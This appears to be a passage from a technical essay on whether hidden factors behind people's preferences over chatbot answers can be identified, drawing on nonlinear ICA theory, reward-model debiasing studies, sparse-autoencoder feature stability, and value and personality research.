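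log p(x | u) − log p(x | u₀) = Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) [λᵢⱼ(u) − λᵢⱼ(u₀)] + a constant

The left side depends only on the distribution of the data. Any rival model that fits the data must therefore produce the same left side from its own factors z̃ and functions T̃. Setting the two right sides equal at nk values of u gives nk linear equations, and the third assumption allows us to solve them:

T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c

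A single matrix A and a list of constants c now connect the rival to the truth. The endless supply of curved alternatives from Darmois's construction has gone. Whether A can still mix the factors depends on what changes between groups. For normal factors, the results are:

| What differs between groups | Groups the theorem needs | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Means only | n + 1 | A linear mixing, including any rotation |
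| Variances only | n + 1 | The order of the factors and a transformation of each one separately |
| Means and variances | 2n + 1 | The same |

The last two rows also require some smoothness. The first row is the case of the two round clouds. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the rotations in that case are a real ambiguity rather than a limitation of their method.

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) proves an earlier theorem that does not assume a particular family of distributions. It requires 2n + 1 values of u at which the slopes and curvatures of the factors' log-densities differ in linearly independent ways. The method trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs of x and u from pairs with u shuffled. With unlimited data, the classifier learns the difference between two log-densities. Both contain the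 same stretching term, so that term cancels here too.

In simulations with 40 groups of 1,000 observations, the method of Khemakhem and colleagues recovered five factors with a mean correlation above 0.95. An ordinary variational autoencoder and two disentanglement methods failed on the same data. The simulated data satisfied the theorem's assumptions by design.

### From continuous data to choices

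Preference data consist of binary choices, which the theorem does not cover. Many different tastes can lead to the same choice, so f is not one-to-one. The published version claimed that the theorem covered such data, but Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim. Their experiments suggest that recovery from discrete data is possible, but they leave the proof to future work.

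We can avoid the problem by again treating each user's whole record as one observation. If each user makes enough varied comparisons, we can estimate their log-odds, which are continuous. In a weighted-sum model, the mixing is then linear. Two countries were enough to separate brevity from warmth in the opening example, while the theorem requires three when the mixing can be nonlinear.

### Which variables qualify?

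A useful variable has to shift people's tastes in several different ways without changing how those tastes turn into choices. Few of the obvious candidates clearly do both:

| Variable | Does it shift tastes differently enough? | Does it leave the mixing unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Probably, but a few countries can separate only a few factors | Doubtful, if habits of answering differ |
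| Language | Probably, much as country does | Unlikely, because people read different texts |
| Time | Slowly across a population, perhaps quickly within a person | Only while the chatbots and instructions stay the same |
| Topic of the prompt | Probably, if people want different things from medical and programming answers | Unlikely, because "short" means something different for each topic |
| Survey answers | Yes, if the questions concern the same tastes | Probably |
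| Randomly assigned response attributes | No, because chance decides who sees what | Yes |

The five countries in Community Alignment meet the theorem's minimum number of groups for two normal factors whose means and variances both vary, or for four whose variances alone vary. Splitting each country into four age groups gives 20 groups, which appears to be enough for nine factors of the first kind. But if age shifts the λs by the same amounts in every country, the 20 groups give only 4 + 3 = 7 independent differences, enough for three such factors. The theorem also requires tastes to be independent of each other within each group, and this may fail if people who like caution also tend to tolerate length in every country.

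Country influences people's tastes, whereas a survey answer is a result of them, and one answer may reflect several tastes at once. Grouping people by such an answer can make independent tastes correlated within each group, which breaks the assumption of independence within groups. Suppose tastes for brevity and caution are independent with variance 1, and people rate how much they like thorough answers. The rating equals their taste for caution minus their taste for brevity, plus noise with variance 1. Among people who give the same rating, those who like brevity more usually like caution more as well, and the two tastes have a correlation of 0.5. A question that reflects only one taste would avoid this problem, but to write it we need to know the taste already.

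Hyvärinen and colleagues use a similar argument to show why the auxiliary variable u generally cannot be a function of the data x. If it were, we could compute an auxiliary variable from any dataset, and Darmois's impossibility result would be false. An analyst therefore can't make the factors identifiable by clustering users on their choices and treating the cluster as side information.

*Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (Liu, 2025) needs no separate auxiliary variable because it uses each factor's own values before and after a given moment. The factors are identifiable, up to their order and a separate transformation of each, if they depend on their own sequences in sufficiently different ways. If Ana's taste for brevity changes from hour to hour and her taste for caution changes over months, this difference could separate them. But if two normally distributed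 factors have the same pattern of persistence after rescaling, any rotation of them fits the data equally well. The mixing must also stay fixed over time, which is unlikely if a developer replaces the chatbot while the data are being collected.

When prompt topics are the side information, it may be unclear whether the factors or the mixing has changed. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of conciseness, whose best level is higher for summaries than for creative writing. We could describe this as a change in the factors, where a person has a stronger taste for brevity when reading summaries, or as a change in the mixing, where the same taste produces different scores on different tasks. The theorem allows changes in the factors but not in the mixing.

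### When a country changes the way people answer

Suppose users' weights on brevity and warmth are independent and normally distributed in each of two countries. We estimate each user's log-odds of choosing a short answer over a long one that is equally warm, and of choosing a warm answer over a cool one of the same length. In the first country, these log-odds equal the user's brevity and warmth weights. In the second, people regard friendly phrases as padding, so a taste for brevity counts against a warm answer, and the log-odds of choosing the warm answer equal the user's warmth weight minus half their brevity weight.

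| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| True variances of brevity and warmth | 1 and 1 | 4 and 3 |
| Variances of the two log-odds | 1 and 1 | 4 and 4 |
| Correlation between the log-odds | 0 | −0.5 |
| Variances of their sum and difference, each divided by √2 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 6 |
| Correlation between the sum and difference | 0 | 0 |

An analyst who assumes that both countries have the same mixing will look for axes that are independent in both. Only the sum and the difference qualify, and they fit the data perfectly. The analyst would report that people differ in these two combined tastes, although everyone in both countries has separate tastes for brevity and warmth. If people in the second country had answered the way people in the first did, the same method would have found the right axes.

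More users from these two countries would not reveal the mistake, because any two such groups have some pair of axes that is uncorrelated in both. Data from a third country could reveal it. If people there answered like those in the first, with variances of 4 for brevity and 1 for warmth, the sum and difference would have a correlation of 0.6. No single pair of axes would then be uncorrelated in all three countries, and the analyst would know that an assumption was wrong.

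Some differences in answering style don't affect the axes. If people in one country answer more decisively, so that all their log-odds double, the analyst will still find the right axes but overstate the strength of those people's tastes.

### Why user identity is different

User identifiers don't help identify factors that are constant for each user, even if a dataset contains thousands of identifiers. Ana's weights on brevity and caution are the same in every comparison she makes, and constants are always independent. Her weights on guardedness and bluntness are also constant, so they are independent too. Requiring independence within each user therefore doesn't rule out any description. The theorem compares how likely the same data are under different values of u, so the factors must vary within each group.

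User identifiers could serve as an auxiliary variable if Ana's tastes varied from one occasion to the next and she made enough comparisons on each occasion to reveal them. Even then, if everyone's tastes were normally distributed and fluctuated by the same amount, differences in users' average tastes would not remove the rotation. Some people's tastes would have to fluctuate more than others', and how much more would have to depend on the factor.

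Response factors do vary within each user's data, because each user sees many answers. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) use this variation in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* by treating each annotator as a separate prediction task. They assume that an annotator's score is a weighted sum of some of the hidden response factors, and that the weights vary enough between annotators. They prove that the space of factors used by every annotator can then be identified from the data, but not the axes within it. They want to remove spurious influences on a reward model, and they count a factor as spurious if some annotators ignore it. Humour would count as spurious if half the population valued it and the rest ignored it, so this method sets aside many of the differences needed to explain human disagreement.

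### A few labels, or pairs with something in common

In a weighted-sum model, measuring the true tastes of a few people can settle the axes for everyone. In the sum-and-difference model, Eva's true weights of 3 and 1 on brevity and warmth became 2 and 1, and Finn's 1 and −1 became 0 and 1. If we know both people's true weights, we can solve for the conversion back:

brevity = first weight + second weight

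warmth = first weight − second weight

The same conversion works for every other user. With K factors, we need K labelled users whose weights are linearly independent, and more if the labels are noisy. If we measure only users' taste for brevity, we learn how to compute everyone's brevity weight, but the other factors stay mixed with each other. A flexible nonlinear model could need many more labels, since no single matrix converts its factors into the true ones.

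Labels also help us locate only the factors we choose to ask about. We can find where brevity lies in the model because we asked about brevity, and we could have found guardedness the same way if we had asked about that.

Pairs of observations can help even when no factor is named. Suppose we know that only one of Eva's tastes changed between two sessions, but not which one. If her taste for warmth rose from 1 to 2, her learned weights move from (2, 1) to (2.5, 0.5). The direction of this change is the warmth axis in the model's coordinates, and one such pair for each factor would reveal all the axes. However, it is difficult to know that nothing else changed between the sessions.

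*The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem (2019)* studies a related case, in which researchers observe two views that mix the same hidden factors differently. One view serves as the auxiliary variable for the other. For preferences, the views might be a person's choices between written answers and their choices between spoken ones. The person's tastes must vary a little between the views, independently for each factor, as they might if the person took part twice, a year apart. If both views perfectly captured exactly the same tastes, each would be a function of the other, and the second would add nothing.

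### Changing one attribute of a response

Developers have more control over the responses than over the users. They can ask a chatbot to rewrite an answer at half the length, show people both versions, and see which one they choose. If the rewrite changes only the length, the log-odds that a user chooses the shorter version directly give the weight that user puts on brevity.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out what such conclusions require, using the theory of causal inference. They treat the prompt and the two responses as a treatment and the choice as its outcome. The question is what a person would have chosen if the responses had been different. Their conditions are sufficient rather than strictly necessary:

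- *Consistency.* The recorded choice is the one the person would make when given those responses.
- *Unconfoundedness.* The texts people see are unrelated to their preferences, as the theorem on three-way choices also required. This fails if medical experts' questions draw answers full of jargon and the experts also like jargon more than other people do.
- *Latent sufficiency.* A limited set of hidden features captures everything about the texts that affects people's scores.
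- *Latent positivity.* Every combination of those features has some chance of appearing. If complete answers are never concise, no data can separate the effects of completeness and conciseness.

If different kinds of user have different aims, each kind must have a chance of seeing every combination of response features, a condition called overlap. Assigning prompts at random doesn't guarantee overlap in the responses, because a chatbot may still make all its cautious answers long.

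Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested near-failures of latent positivity on a dataset with ratings of each answer's truthfulness and instruction-following. They simulated a user who gave these qualities weights of ¼ and ¾, and varied the correlation between them in the training data. They then tested the reward models on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs where the correlation was negative:

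| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The problem is hard to detect with the ordinary test, where accuracy falls by less than two points (middle column). The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to normal practice. Because all combinations still occurred in training, the problem is a shortage of informative data rather than a failure of identifiability.

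Their second experiment removed the overlap. It used comparisons judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness, and the two groups of judges had written different kinds of prompt. When the training data paired each group only with its own kind of prompt, three reward models all scored below 55% at predicting the group's choices on the other kind. Accuracy rose as the researchers mixed the prompts. A model with a separate output for each aim did better than one that took the aim as an input, and penalising information that revealed the aim helped further. All three models received the judge's aim as a label, which real datasets seldom contain. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend collecting data through targeted interventions instead of relying on new architectures.

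When an intervention isn't possible, a measured attribute can still separate some response factors from others. Ng and colleagues divide the hidden factors into those that depend on an observed attribute, such as length, and those that do not. They prove that two values of the attribute can be enough to identify the space of unrelated factors. Any feature built only from unrelated factors has the same distribution at both values. Adding a length-related factor to the feature would change its distribution, because the proof assumes that length affects the probability of every event that depends on such a factor.

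This method would discard caution if cautious answers were usually longer, because caution would then depend on length. Rewriting each answer at a randomly chosen length would solve this if the caveats stayed in place. But asking for a shorter answer often removes caveats first, which changes caution as well as length. Even an accurate intervention on length only clarifies what the brevity axis means, and cannot show that brevity is one of the main ways in which people differ.

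### How many users?

These theorems describe what happens with unlimited data. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, credits the first result for limited data to Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, and offers a faster rate. By Jiang's account, the earlier style of analysis requires 16 times as much data to halve the error in the recovered factors, and the new one only four times as much. The proposed sample size is proportional to

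(d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ)

where d is the number of factors, ε is one minus the mean correlation coefficient, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Δ measures how far apart the groups are: it is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, between any two groups' factors.

The formula's assumptions do not support it, though it would be useful for planning a study. Jiang requires only that Δ be positive, meaning that every two groups differ in some way. Jiang attributes this condition to Hyvärinen and colleagues, but theirs is much stronger. If the factors are normal and only their means differ between groups, Δ is positive, but no amount of data can determine the factors' rotation when we must also learn their distributions. The training objective is then flat along the rotation, whereas Jiang's proof assumes that it curves upwards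 in every direction.

Jiang's argument that no method could need less data has a separate flaw. It uses a family of problems that share one mixing function and differ only in the signs of the factors' means. The same unmixing function solves them all, so a method can recover the factors without working out which problem produced the data.

Jiang's experiments do not show the predicted rate either. Going from 500 to 10,000 observations should cut the error by about 78%, but the fitted trend implies a cut of only about 0.4% in the best of the nine training set-ups designed to find this effect. Jiang attributes this to imperfect optimisation and notes that the error fell when training started near the true solution, though only from 0.58 to 0.51. According to the practical guidelines, 5,000 observations should reduce the error to 0.10 for ten factors with Δ = 1. In another experiment with those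 settings, the error was between 0.53 and 0.65 and tended to rise with longer training.

A method that learns by telling groups apart can also fail when data are limited. Khemakhem and colleagues created data in which one observed variable was enough to identify the group. An earlier contrastive method classified the groups accurately but did not separate the factors. Their own method, which models the whole distribution, did recover the factors. Similarly, a classifier trained to recognise users' countries could rely on one conspicuous taste and learn little about their other tastes.

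For user factors, the relevant sample size is the number of people, no matter how many choices each person makes. If PRISM's participants were divided equally among five countries, each group would have only about 300 people. Without a reliable formula for how many people are needed, an analyst can simulate groups of that size with known tastes and check whether the method recovers those tastes.

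## Can structural assumptions replace side information?

Sometimes an analyst has only users' choices, with no countries, survey answers or rewritten responses to help. The remaining option is to assume more about how the hidden factors produce the data. Darmois's construction gives endless rival factors because it allows the mixing to take any form. Researchers have proved that several stronger assumptions remove enough of the rivals:

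| Assumption | What remains unknown about the factors |
|---|---|
| The mixing preserves angles | Their order and signs, a shift, and one common scale |
| Each factor affects a sufficiently distinct set of observed variables | Their order and a transformation of each one separately |
| The mixing is linear in pieces, and the factors follow a mixture of normal distributions | Any linear transformation and shift, or only order, scale and shift if the normal groups differ in the right way |
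| The mixing is very smooth, and the factors' distribution has a sharp corner | Their order and signs, and a shift |
| Each factor dominates some of the observed variables | Their order and a transformation of each one separately |

For preferences, the observed variables can again be each user's log-odds on a fixed list of comparisons, and the factors are the user's tastes.

### Mixing that preserves angles

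A conformal map preserves angles, so near any point it only rotates, reflects and rescales. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) proved in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* that conformal mixing makes independent factors identifiable if at most one of them is normally distributed. With two factors, their results cover both bounded factors and factors that can take any value.

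Suppose tastes for brevity and warmth are independent and uniform, so that users fill a square evenly. Now suppose a disc inside the square is twisted, so that each user in it turns about its centre by an angle that shrinks to zero at the edge. The twist preserves areas, so users still fill the square evenly and the two new coordinates are also independent and uniform, but each one mixes both tastes. An analyst who assumes only that the mixing preserves areas can't rule out these coordinates. Buchholz and colleagues prove that this weaker assumption is not enough to identify the tastes in general. Assuming that the mixing is conformal rules out the twist, because the twist distorts angles.

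Independent mechanism analysis restricts the mixing to a broader class, orthogonal maps, in which small changes in different factors move the data in perpendicular directions. Buchholz and colleagues show that this restriction rules out alternative mixings reachable from the true one by small continuous changes, but they leave open whether more distant alternatives exist.

The choice of questions partly determines whether people's tastes have perpendicular effects. Suppose users compare a short answer with a long one that is equally warm, and a warm answer with a cool one of the same length. A taste for brevity changes only the log-odds in the first comparison and a taste for warmth only those in the second, so the effects are perpendicular. If the same users also compare a short, warm answer with a long, cool one, both tastes affect the log-odds in that comparison, and the effects are no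 longer perpendicular.

### The sparsest axes

*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) instead assumes that each observed variable depends on only some of the factors. Its condition, structural sparsity, requires that for every factor there is a set of observed variables that have only that factor in common. The analyst then looks for the mixing that fits the data with the fewest connections.

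The same three comparisons show how this works. Suppose the two tastes are independent and normal with variance 1, so that independence cannot rule out any rotation. Each row gives the effect of the two factors on a user's log-odds:

| Comparison | Brevity, warmth | After a 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Short over long, equally warm | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Warm over cool, equally long | 0, 1 | 0.71, −0.71 |
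| Short and warm over long and cool | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |

The true matrix has four nonzero entries and the rotated one has five. If each row is plotted as a point on a plane, a row has a zero entry when its point lies on an axis, so the sparsest matrix comes from the perpendicular axes that pass through the most points. The true axes pass through two points. Axes at 45 degrees to them pass through one, and axes at any other angle pass through none, which leaves all six entries nonzero. The analyst therefore rejects every rotation except those that only reorder the factors or flip their signs.

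A rotation of a matrix with structural sparsity can be just as sparse as the original, although Zheng and colleagues write that any rotation is less sparse. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) describes three comparisons that each involve two of three tastes. Any two comparisons share exactly one taste, so the matrix has structural sparsity, and it has six nonzero entries. If we rotate the axes so that the first row lies along the first axis and the second row lies in the plane of the first two, the matrix becomes triangular and still has six nonzero entries. Another assumption in their theorem excludes the rotated matrix, but that assumption refers to the true matrix, which the analyst doesn't know.

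*Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) notes that the nonlinear theorem also requires every factor to meet the condition, and that it fails when some factors depend on each other or when there are more observed variables than factors. Preference data could easily have both problems.

A simpler version relies on anchor features, which are observed variables that depend on a single factor. The first two comparisons in the table are anchors. *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) explains how to find anchors without knowing the factors. Two anchors for the same factor have proportional correlations with the other variables. The method works only if no other variables show the same pattern. If a chatbot's warm answers are usually short, many comparisons will be between a short, warm answer and a long, cool one. These comparisons would also have proportional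 correlations, so they would look like anchors for a single taste.

### When the true factors are dense

Now suppose the same people see only two comparisons: short and warm against long and cool, and short and cool against long and warm. The true rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with no zeros. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns them into (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), with two zeros. In the sparsest description, people therefore differ in two combined tastes, brevity plus warmth and brevity minus warmth. This description is wrong, and adding more users would not correct it.

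The people are the same in both examples. Sparsity recovered their separate tastes when some comparisons varied only one quality, but not when every comparison varied both. *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity* (2024) proves a related limit for linear mixtures. An analyst who uses only correlations and sparsity cannot identify the factors unless the two factors in each pair influence sufficiently different sets of observed variables.

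*Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) allows every observed variable to depend on every factor. It requires each factor to dominate at least two observed variables, raising one and lowering the other, and its full condition on how widely the effects spread is stricter. The factors need not be independent. The method limits the factors' total effect on any one variable and, within that limit, makes the effects as different from each other as possible.

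In simulated linear mixtures of five dependent factors, with 60 observed variables, this method recovered the factors with a mean correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.71 for a method that penalised dense mixing and 0.53 for an ordinary autoencoder. The theorem requires at least twice as many observed variables as factors, and in practice the method seems to need more. With three factors in a nonlinear mixture, its recovery score fell from 0.90 with 40 observed variables to 0.64 with five, and with five the method that penalised dense mixing did better.

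Half of the requirement is easy to meet with preferences. Swapping the two answers in a comparison reverses the sign of its log-odds, so a taste that raises the log-odds in one version lowers them in the other. Finding comparisons that one taste dominates is harder. No single taste dominates either of the two trade-off comparisons, and Nguyen and Fu's method would also select the sum and the difference there, since those axes make the effects as different as possible.

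### The shape of people's tastes

Other results combine a restriction on the mixing with an assumption about how the factors vary across the population. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the factors follow a mixture of normal distributions, as they would if the population consisted of several groups. It also assumes that the mixing is piecewise affine, meaning linear plus a constant within each of many regions. Neural networks with ReLU units, which are common, have this form.

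With these assumptions, and a mild condition that limits how often different factors produce the same data, the data determine the factors' distribution up to a linear transformation and a shift. Finding the individual axes also requires that the factors be independent within each group and that, for some pair of groups, the ratio of variances differ from factor to factor. The two countries in the earlier example meet the variance requirement because only the variance of brevity differs between them. An analyst who accepts the assumptions would not need to know who lives in which country.

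This is consistent with the earlier point that clusters of choices can't serve as side information, because that argument allowed any smooth mixing. Kivva and colleagues show that their result also fails if the mixing can take any form. In their experiment on handwritten digits, the individual axes were also less reproducible than the space as a whole. Across ten training runs, the coordinates had an average correlation of about 0.7, which rose above 0.9 after the researchers aligned the runs with a linear transformation.

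*Kinks vs. Smoothness* (Manring and Huang, 2026) makes nearly the opposite assumptions. It assumes that the mixing is real analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near each point, and that the factors are independent and share a known distribution with a corner. The main example is the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply in the middle and declines steadily on either side.

For two Laplace factors, the logarithm of the joint density is shaped like a pyramid, with creases along the lines where one factor equals its central value. A smooth change of factors can't create or remove a crease. If a rival pair of factors has the same distribution, its creases must fall on the true ones, which ties each rival factor to one true factor. For two normal factors, the surface is a dome without creases, so the factors can be rotated without changing their joint distribution.

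With 15 factors in one type of simulated mixture, Manring and Huang recovered Laplace factors with a mean correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.51 for normal factors. Factors from a Laplace distribution with its tails cut off reached only 0.48, although the theorem covers this case. Manring and Huang had predicted this failure. When factors have a limited range, a smooth network can approximate, to any accuracy, the alternative solutions that the theorem rules out, so the theorem doesn't help the training procedure avoid them. They argue that piecewise-affine networks have the same weakness, and that an analyst must know something substantive about the true mixing.

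To apply their theorem to preferences, we would need to believe that the distribution of each taste has a corner, perhaps because most people are nearly indifferent and a few care a great deal. No finite sample can distinguish a corner from a tight curve, and noise in users' estimated log-odds would round it off. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) proves for its class of models that if we instead leave the distribution open, exact identifiability fails for almost every setting of the parameters. Fixing the distribution's mean, variance and any finite number of further moments does not restore it.

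### Few tastes or few differences?

"Preferences are sparse" could mean that each person cares about few things, or that each pair of responses differs in few ways. Either can be true without the other. Ana might care about twenty qualities but compare responses that differ in only one, or she might care only about brevity but compare responses that differ in length, warmth, vocabulary and layout.

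The two claims also help identify different factors. If responses differ in few ways, sparsity can help find response factors, such as the use of emojis. The sparse autoencoder in *What's In My Human Feedback?* relies on this and does not require people to have few tastes. If each person cares about few things, sparsity in the users' weights can help find user factors. Varimax uses a version of this assumption and can fail when people hold many tastes at once.

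A third possibility is that people care about many things but differ from the average in only a few. Almost everyone dislikes spelling mistakes and factual errors, so few people have sparse weights. Subtracting the population's average weights from each person's might leave sparse differences. But penalising the original weights could produce different axes from penalising the differences, even with the same choice data.

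The evidence for these theorems comes from simulations and data such as images, share prices and gene activity, so it does not show whether any of the three claims is true of people's preferences.

### Sparse autoencoders as a test

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers train on the internal vectors of language models, are the largest practical test of whether sparsity determines a unique set of axes. If it does, two training runs should find the same features.

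In theory, structural assumptions can replace side information. The main requirement is the spark condition, under which two different sparse combinations of features never add up to the same vector. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) applies an existing theorem to TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active. If two of these autoencoders meet the spark condition and perfectly reconstruct the same sufficiently varied data, their features are the same except for order and scale. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) similarly concludes that the hidden factors in a network's internal vectors are in general identifiable only up to a linear transformation, but that sparsity and the spark condition make it possible to recover them individually.

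Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders as well as possible and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. Two with about 32,000 features each, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any other run.

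The threshold is also fairly lenient. The cosine between "brevity" and an equal mixture of brevity and warmth is 0.71, so the two would count as the same feature. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also checking whether removing each of two matched features has the same effect on the model's output.

Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as an autoencoder gets more features, or more active features per input, and rises with longer training. Autoencoders with a ReLU unit and a penalty on total activity overlapped more than TopK ones. Song and colleagues found the reverse in synthetic data, where TopK autoencoders scored 0.97 for recovering the true features and ReLU ones scored 0.63. One likely reason is that their TopK autoencoders used the true number of active features. Nobody knows that number for a language model, and their TopK autoencoders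 reached an average similarity between runs of about 0.80 there.

The most common features are more stable than the overall figures suggest. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained autoencoders of increasing size on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the features in the 4,000-feature autoencoders reappeared in every larger one, up to 131,000 features. They explain this with a theorem that, under suitable conditions, a small autoencoder finds the most common features in the data, and a larger one keeps them and adds rarer ones. But people don't necessarily disagree about the features that are common in text. Political slant, for example, may be rare in a set of chatbot answers and still be one of the main things users disagree about, and small autoencoders would then miss it.

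The unstable features are partly reproducible as a group. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones contributed little to reconstructing the model's vectors, and many responded to fragments of words. Individually they did not recur, but together they covered much the same space in every run. This is the rotation problem again, confined to part of the model, because the axes within that shared space change from run to run.

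A clear label does not show that a feature is stable. Paulo and Belrose asked a language model to explain each feature, then tested how well the explanation predicted when the feature was active. The explanation for one feature, which represented abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.87, even though the feature's closest counterpart in the other run was unrelated. For the same reason, the readable labels that GPT-4 gave to learned preference axes are weak evidence that the axes are stable.

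### Making the features identifiable

Even a stable list of features might not be enough. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some lists, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well but activate different features for the same input. Two runs could both learn warmth and brevity as features but mark different answers as warm.

The design differs from standard TopK in three ways. Features can have negative values, so one feature can represent both warm and cold. A penalty discourages features that are active together from pointing in similar directions. The encoder works in several steps, which lets it find better combinations of features. A proof shows that the features and their values are then nearly identifiable if the reconstruction is accurate, the features remain distinct enough and the data contain varied combinations.

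| Data and design | Average similarity of matched features | Overlap in which features are active |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, standard TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Synthetic, all three changes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia 160M, standard TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Pythia 160M, negative values only | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Pythia 160M, all three changes | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The full design worked almost perfectly on the simpler of two synthetic datasets but did slightly worse than the standard one on a real language model, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error of the designs tested there. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to optimisation. Better reconstruction does not guarantee more agreement between runs, and the two can improve at very different speeds. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained autoencoders on a small network that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction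 stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, while agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 passes.

### When every run agrees

Agreement between runs is necessary before anyone can trust individual axes. If one run produces axes for brevity and warmth and the next produces their sum and difference, at least one of them has the wrong axes. But low agreement can understate how well each run recovered the true features. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, autoencoders had room for 160 features when only 80 existed. They recovered the true features with a score of 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77, because several learned features could match the same true one and different runs learned different versions.

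The more serious problem for preference research is that runs can agree closely on the wrong axes. In the example with two trade-off comparisons, a sparsity penalty favours the sum and the difference whatever the seed, so a hundred runs that optimise it well would agree perfectly on the wrong answer. Data can cause the same problem because, as Peng and colleagues point out, two features that always occur together are impossible to separate. If every cautious answer in a dataset is also long, each run can learn a single "long and cautious" feature, and adding more seeds will not split it.

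The training procedure can also make runs agree. When Liu restarted inactive features during training, the similarity between runs jumped to 0.89 by the tenth pass, then fell below the level of runs without restarts. Liu calls the jump a "phantom consistency artifact" because it came from the training dynamics rather than structure in the data.

Researchers can look for a shared bias by changing something all the runs have in common. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders on five different collections of text and found that any two shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, the figure was mostly zero and never above 15%. An equivalent test for preferences would refit the model on different comparisons. Replacing the two trade-off comparisons with ones that vary brevity and warmth separately would change the sparsest axes and reveal the mistake. But if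 every chatbot tends to make its cautious answers long, the model could find a "long and cautious" dimension in every dataset even though it combines two separate tastes.

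## Which known human differences could confirm a learned factor?

One way to catch a false dimension that appears in every preference dataset is to compare it with information about users that doesn't come from their choices between chatbot answers. The Inglehart–Welzel value dimensions, Schwartz's theory of basic values and the Big Five personality traits are natural candidates for this comparison because they come from decades of social science research measuring how people differ.

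### Values and personality traits

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel applied factor analysis to ten indicators from the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and has reached almost 100 countries. The indicators included national pride and the importance of God in people's lives. The analysis produced two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance. Together they account for more than 70% of the variation between countries on those indicators. Countries have mostly kept their relative positions since the 1990s, and richer and more democratic countries have higher self-expression scores.

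These dimensions summarise national averages, and people within a country may not differ in the same ways as countries do. In a different survey, of people's general beliefs, researchers in Hong Kong found five factors among individuals but only two among countries.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz started instead from the theory that people everywhere must meet their bodily needs, cooperate with others and keep their groups going. From this he derived ten basic values, including security, tradition, achievement and benevolence. He asked people how important each value was as a guiding principle, and plotted the values so that those with similar patterns of ratings lay close together. They formed a rough circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Researchers have found much the same circle in dozens of countries, although neighbouring values often overlap.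 Adults' value priorities change slowly and help predict how they vote, but their links with everyday behaviour are usually modest.

The artificial users in the EM-DPO experiment were based on the Big Five personality traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists derived the traits by collecting adjectives that people use to describe each other, asking people to rate themselves or acquaintances on them, and applying factor analysis to the ratings. The five factors have reappeared in many languages, but some analyses favour six, and anthropologists did not find the five among the Tsimane, forager-farmers in Bolivia. Adults largely keep the same rank relative to one another on each trait over several years. Conscientiousness predicts job performance and longevity, though again the correlations are modest.

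None of these researchers had chatbots in mind. People could have a real and lasting preference for short answers that matches nothing in the three structures, so a learned factor that matches none of them may still be real.

### Why a match does not settle the axes

Inglehart and Welzel had to choose a rotation, as did the psychologists who established the Big Five, and both usually used varimax. Their axes therefore have the same ambiguity as those of a preference model. For example, Hans Eysenck described personality in terms of extraversion and neuroticism, while Jeffrey Gray proposed rotating those axes to obtain anxiety and impulsivity. Questionnaire answers could not show which axes were better, so Gray used other evidence, such as the effects of anti-anxiety drugs on animals.

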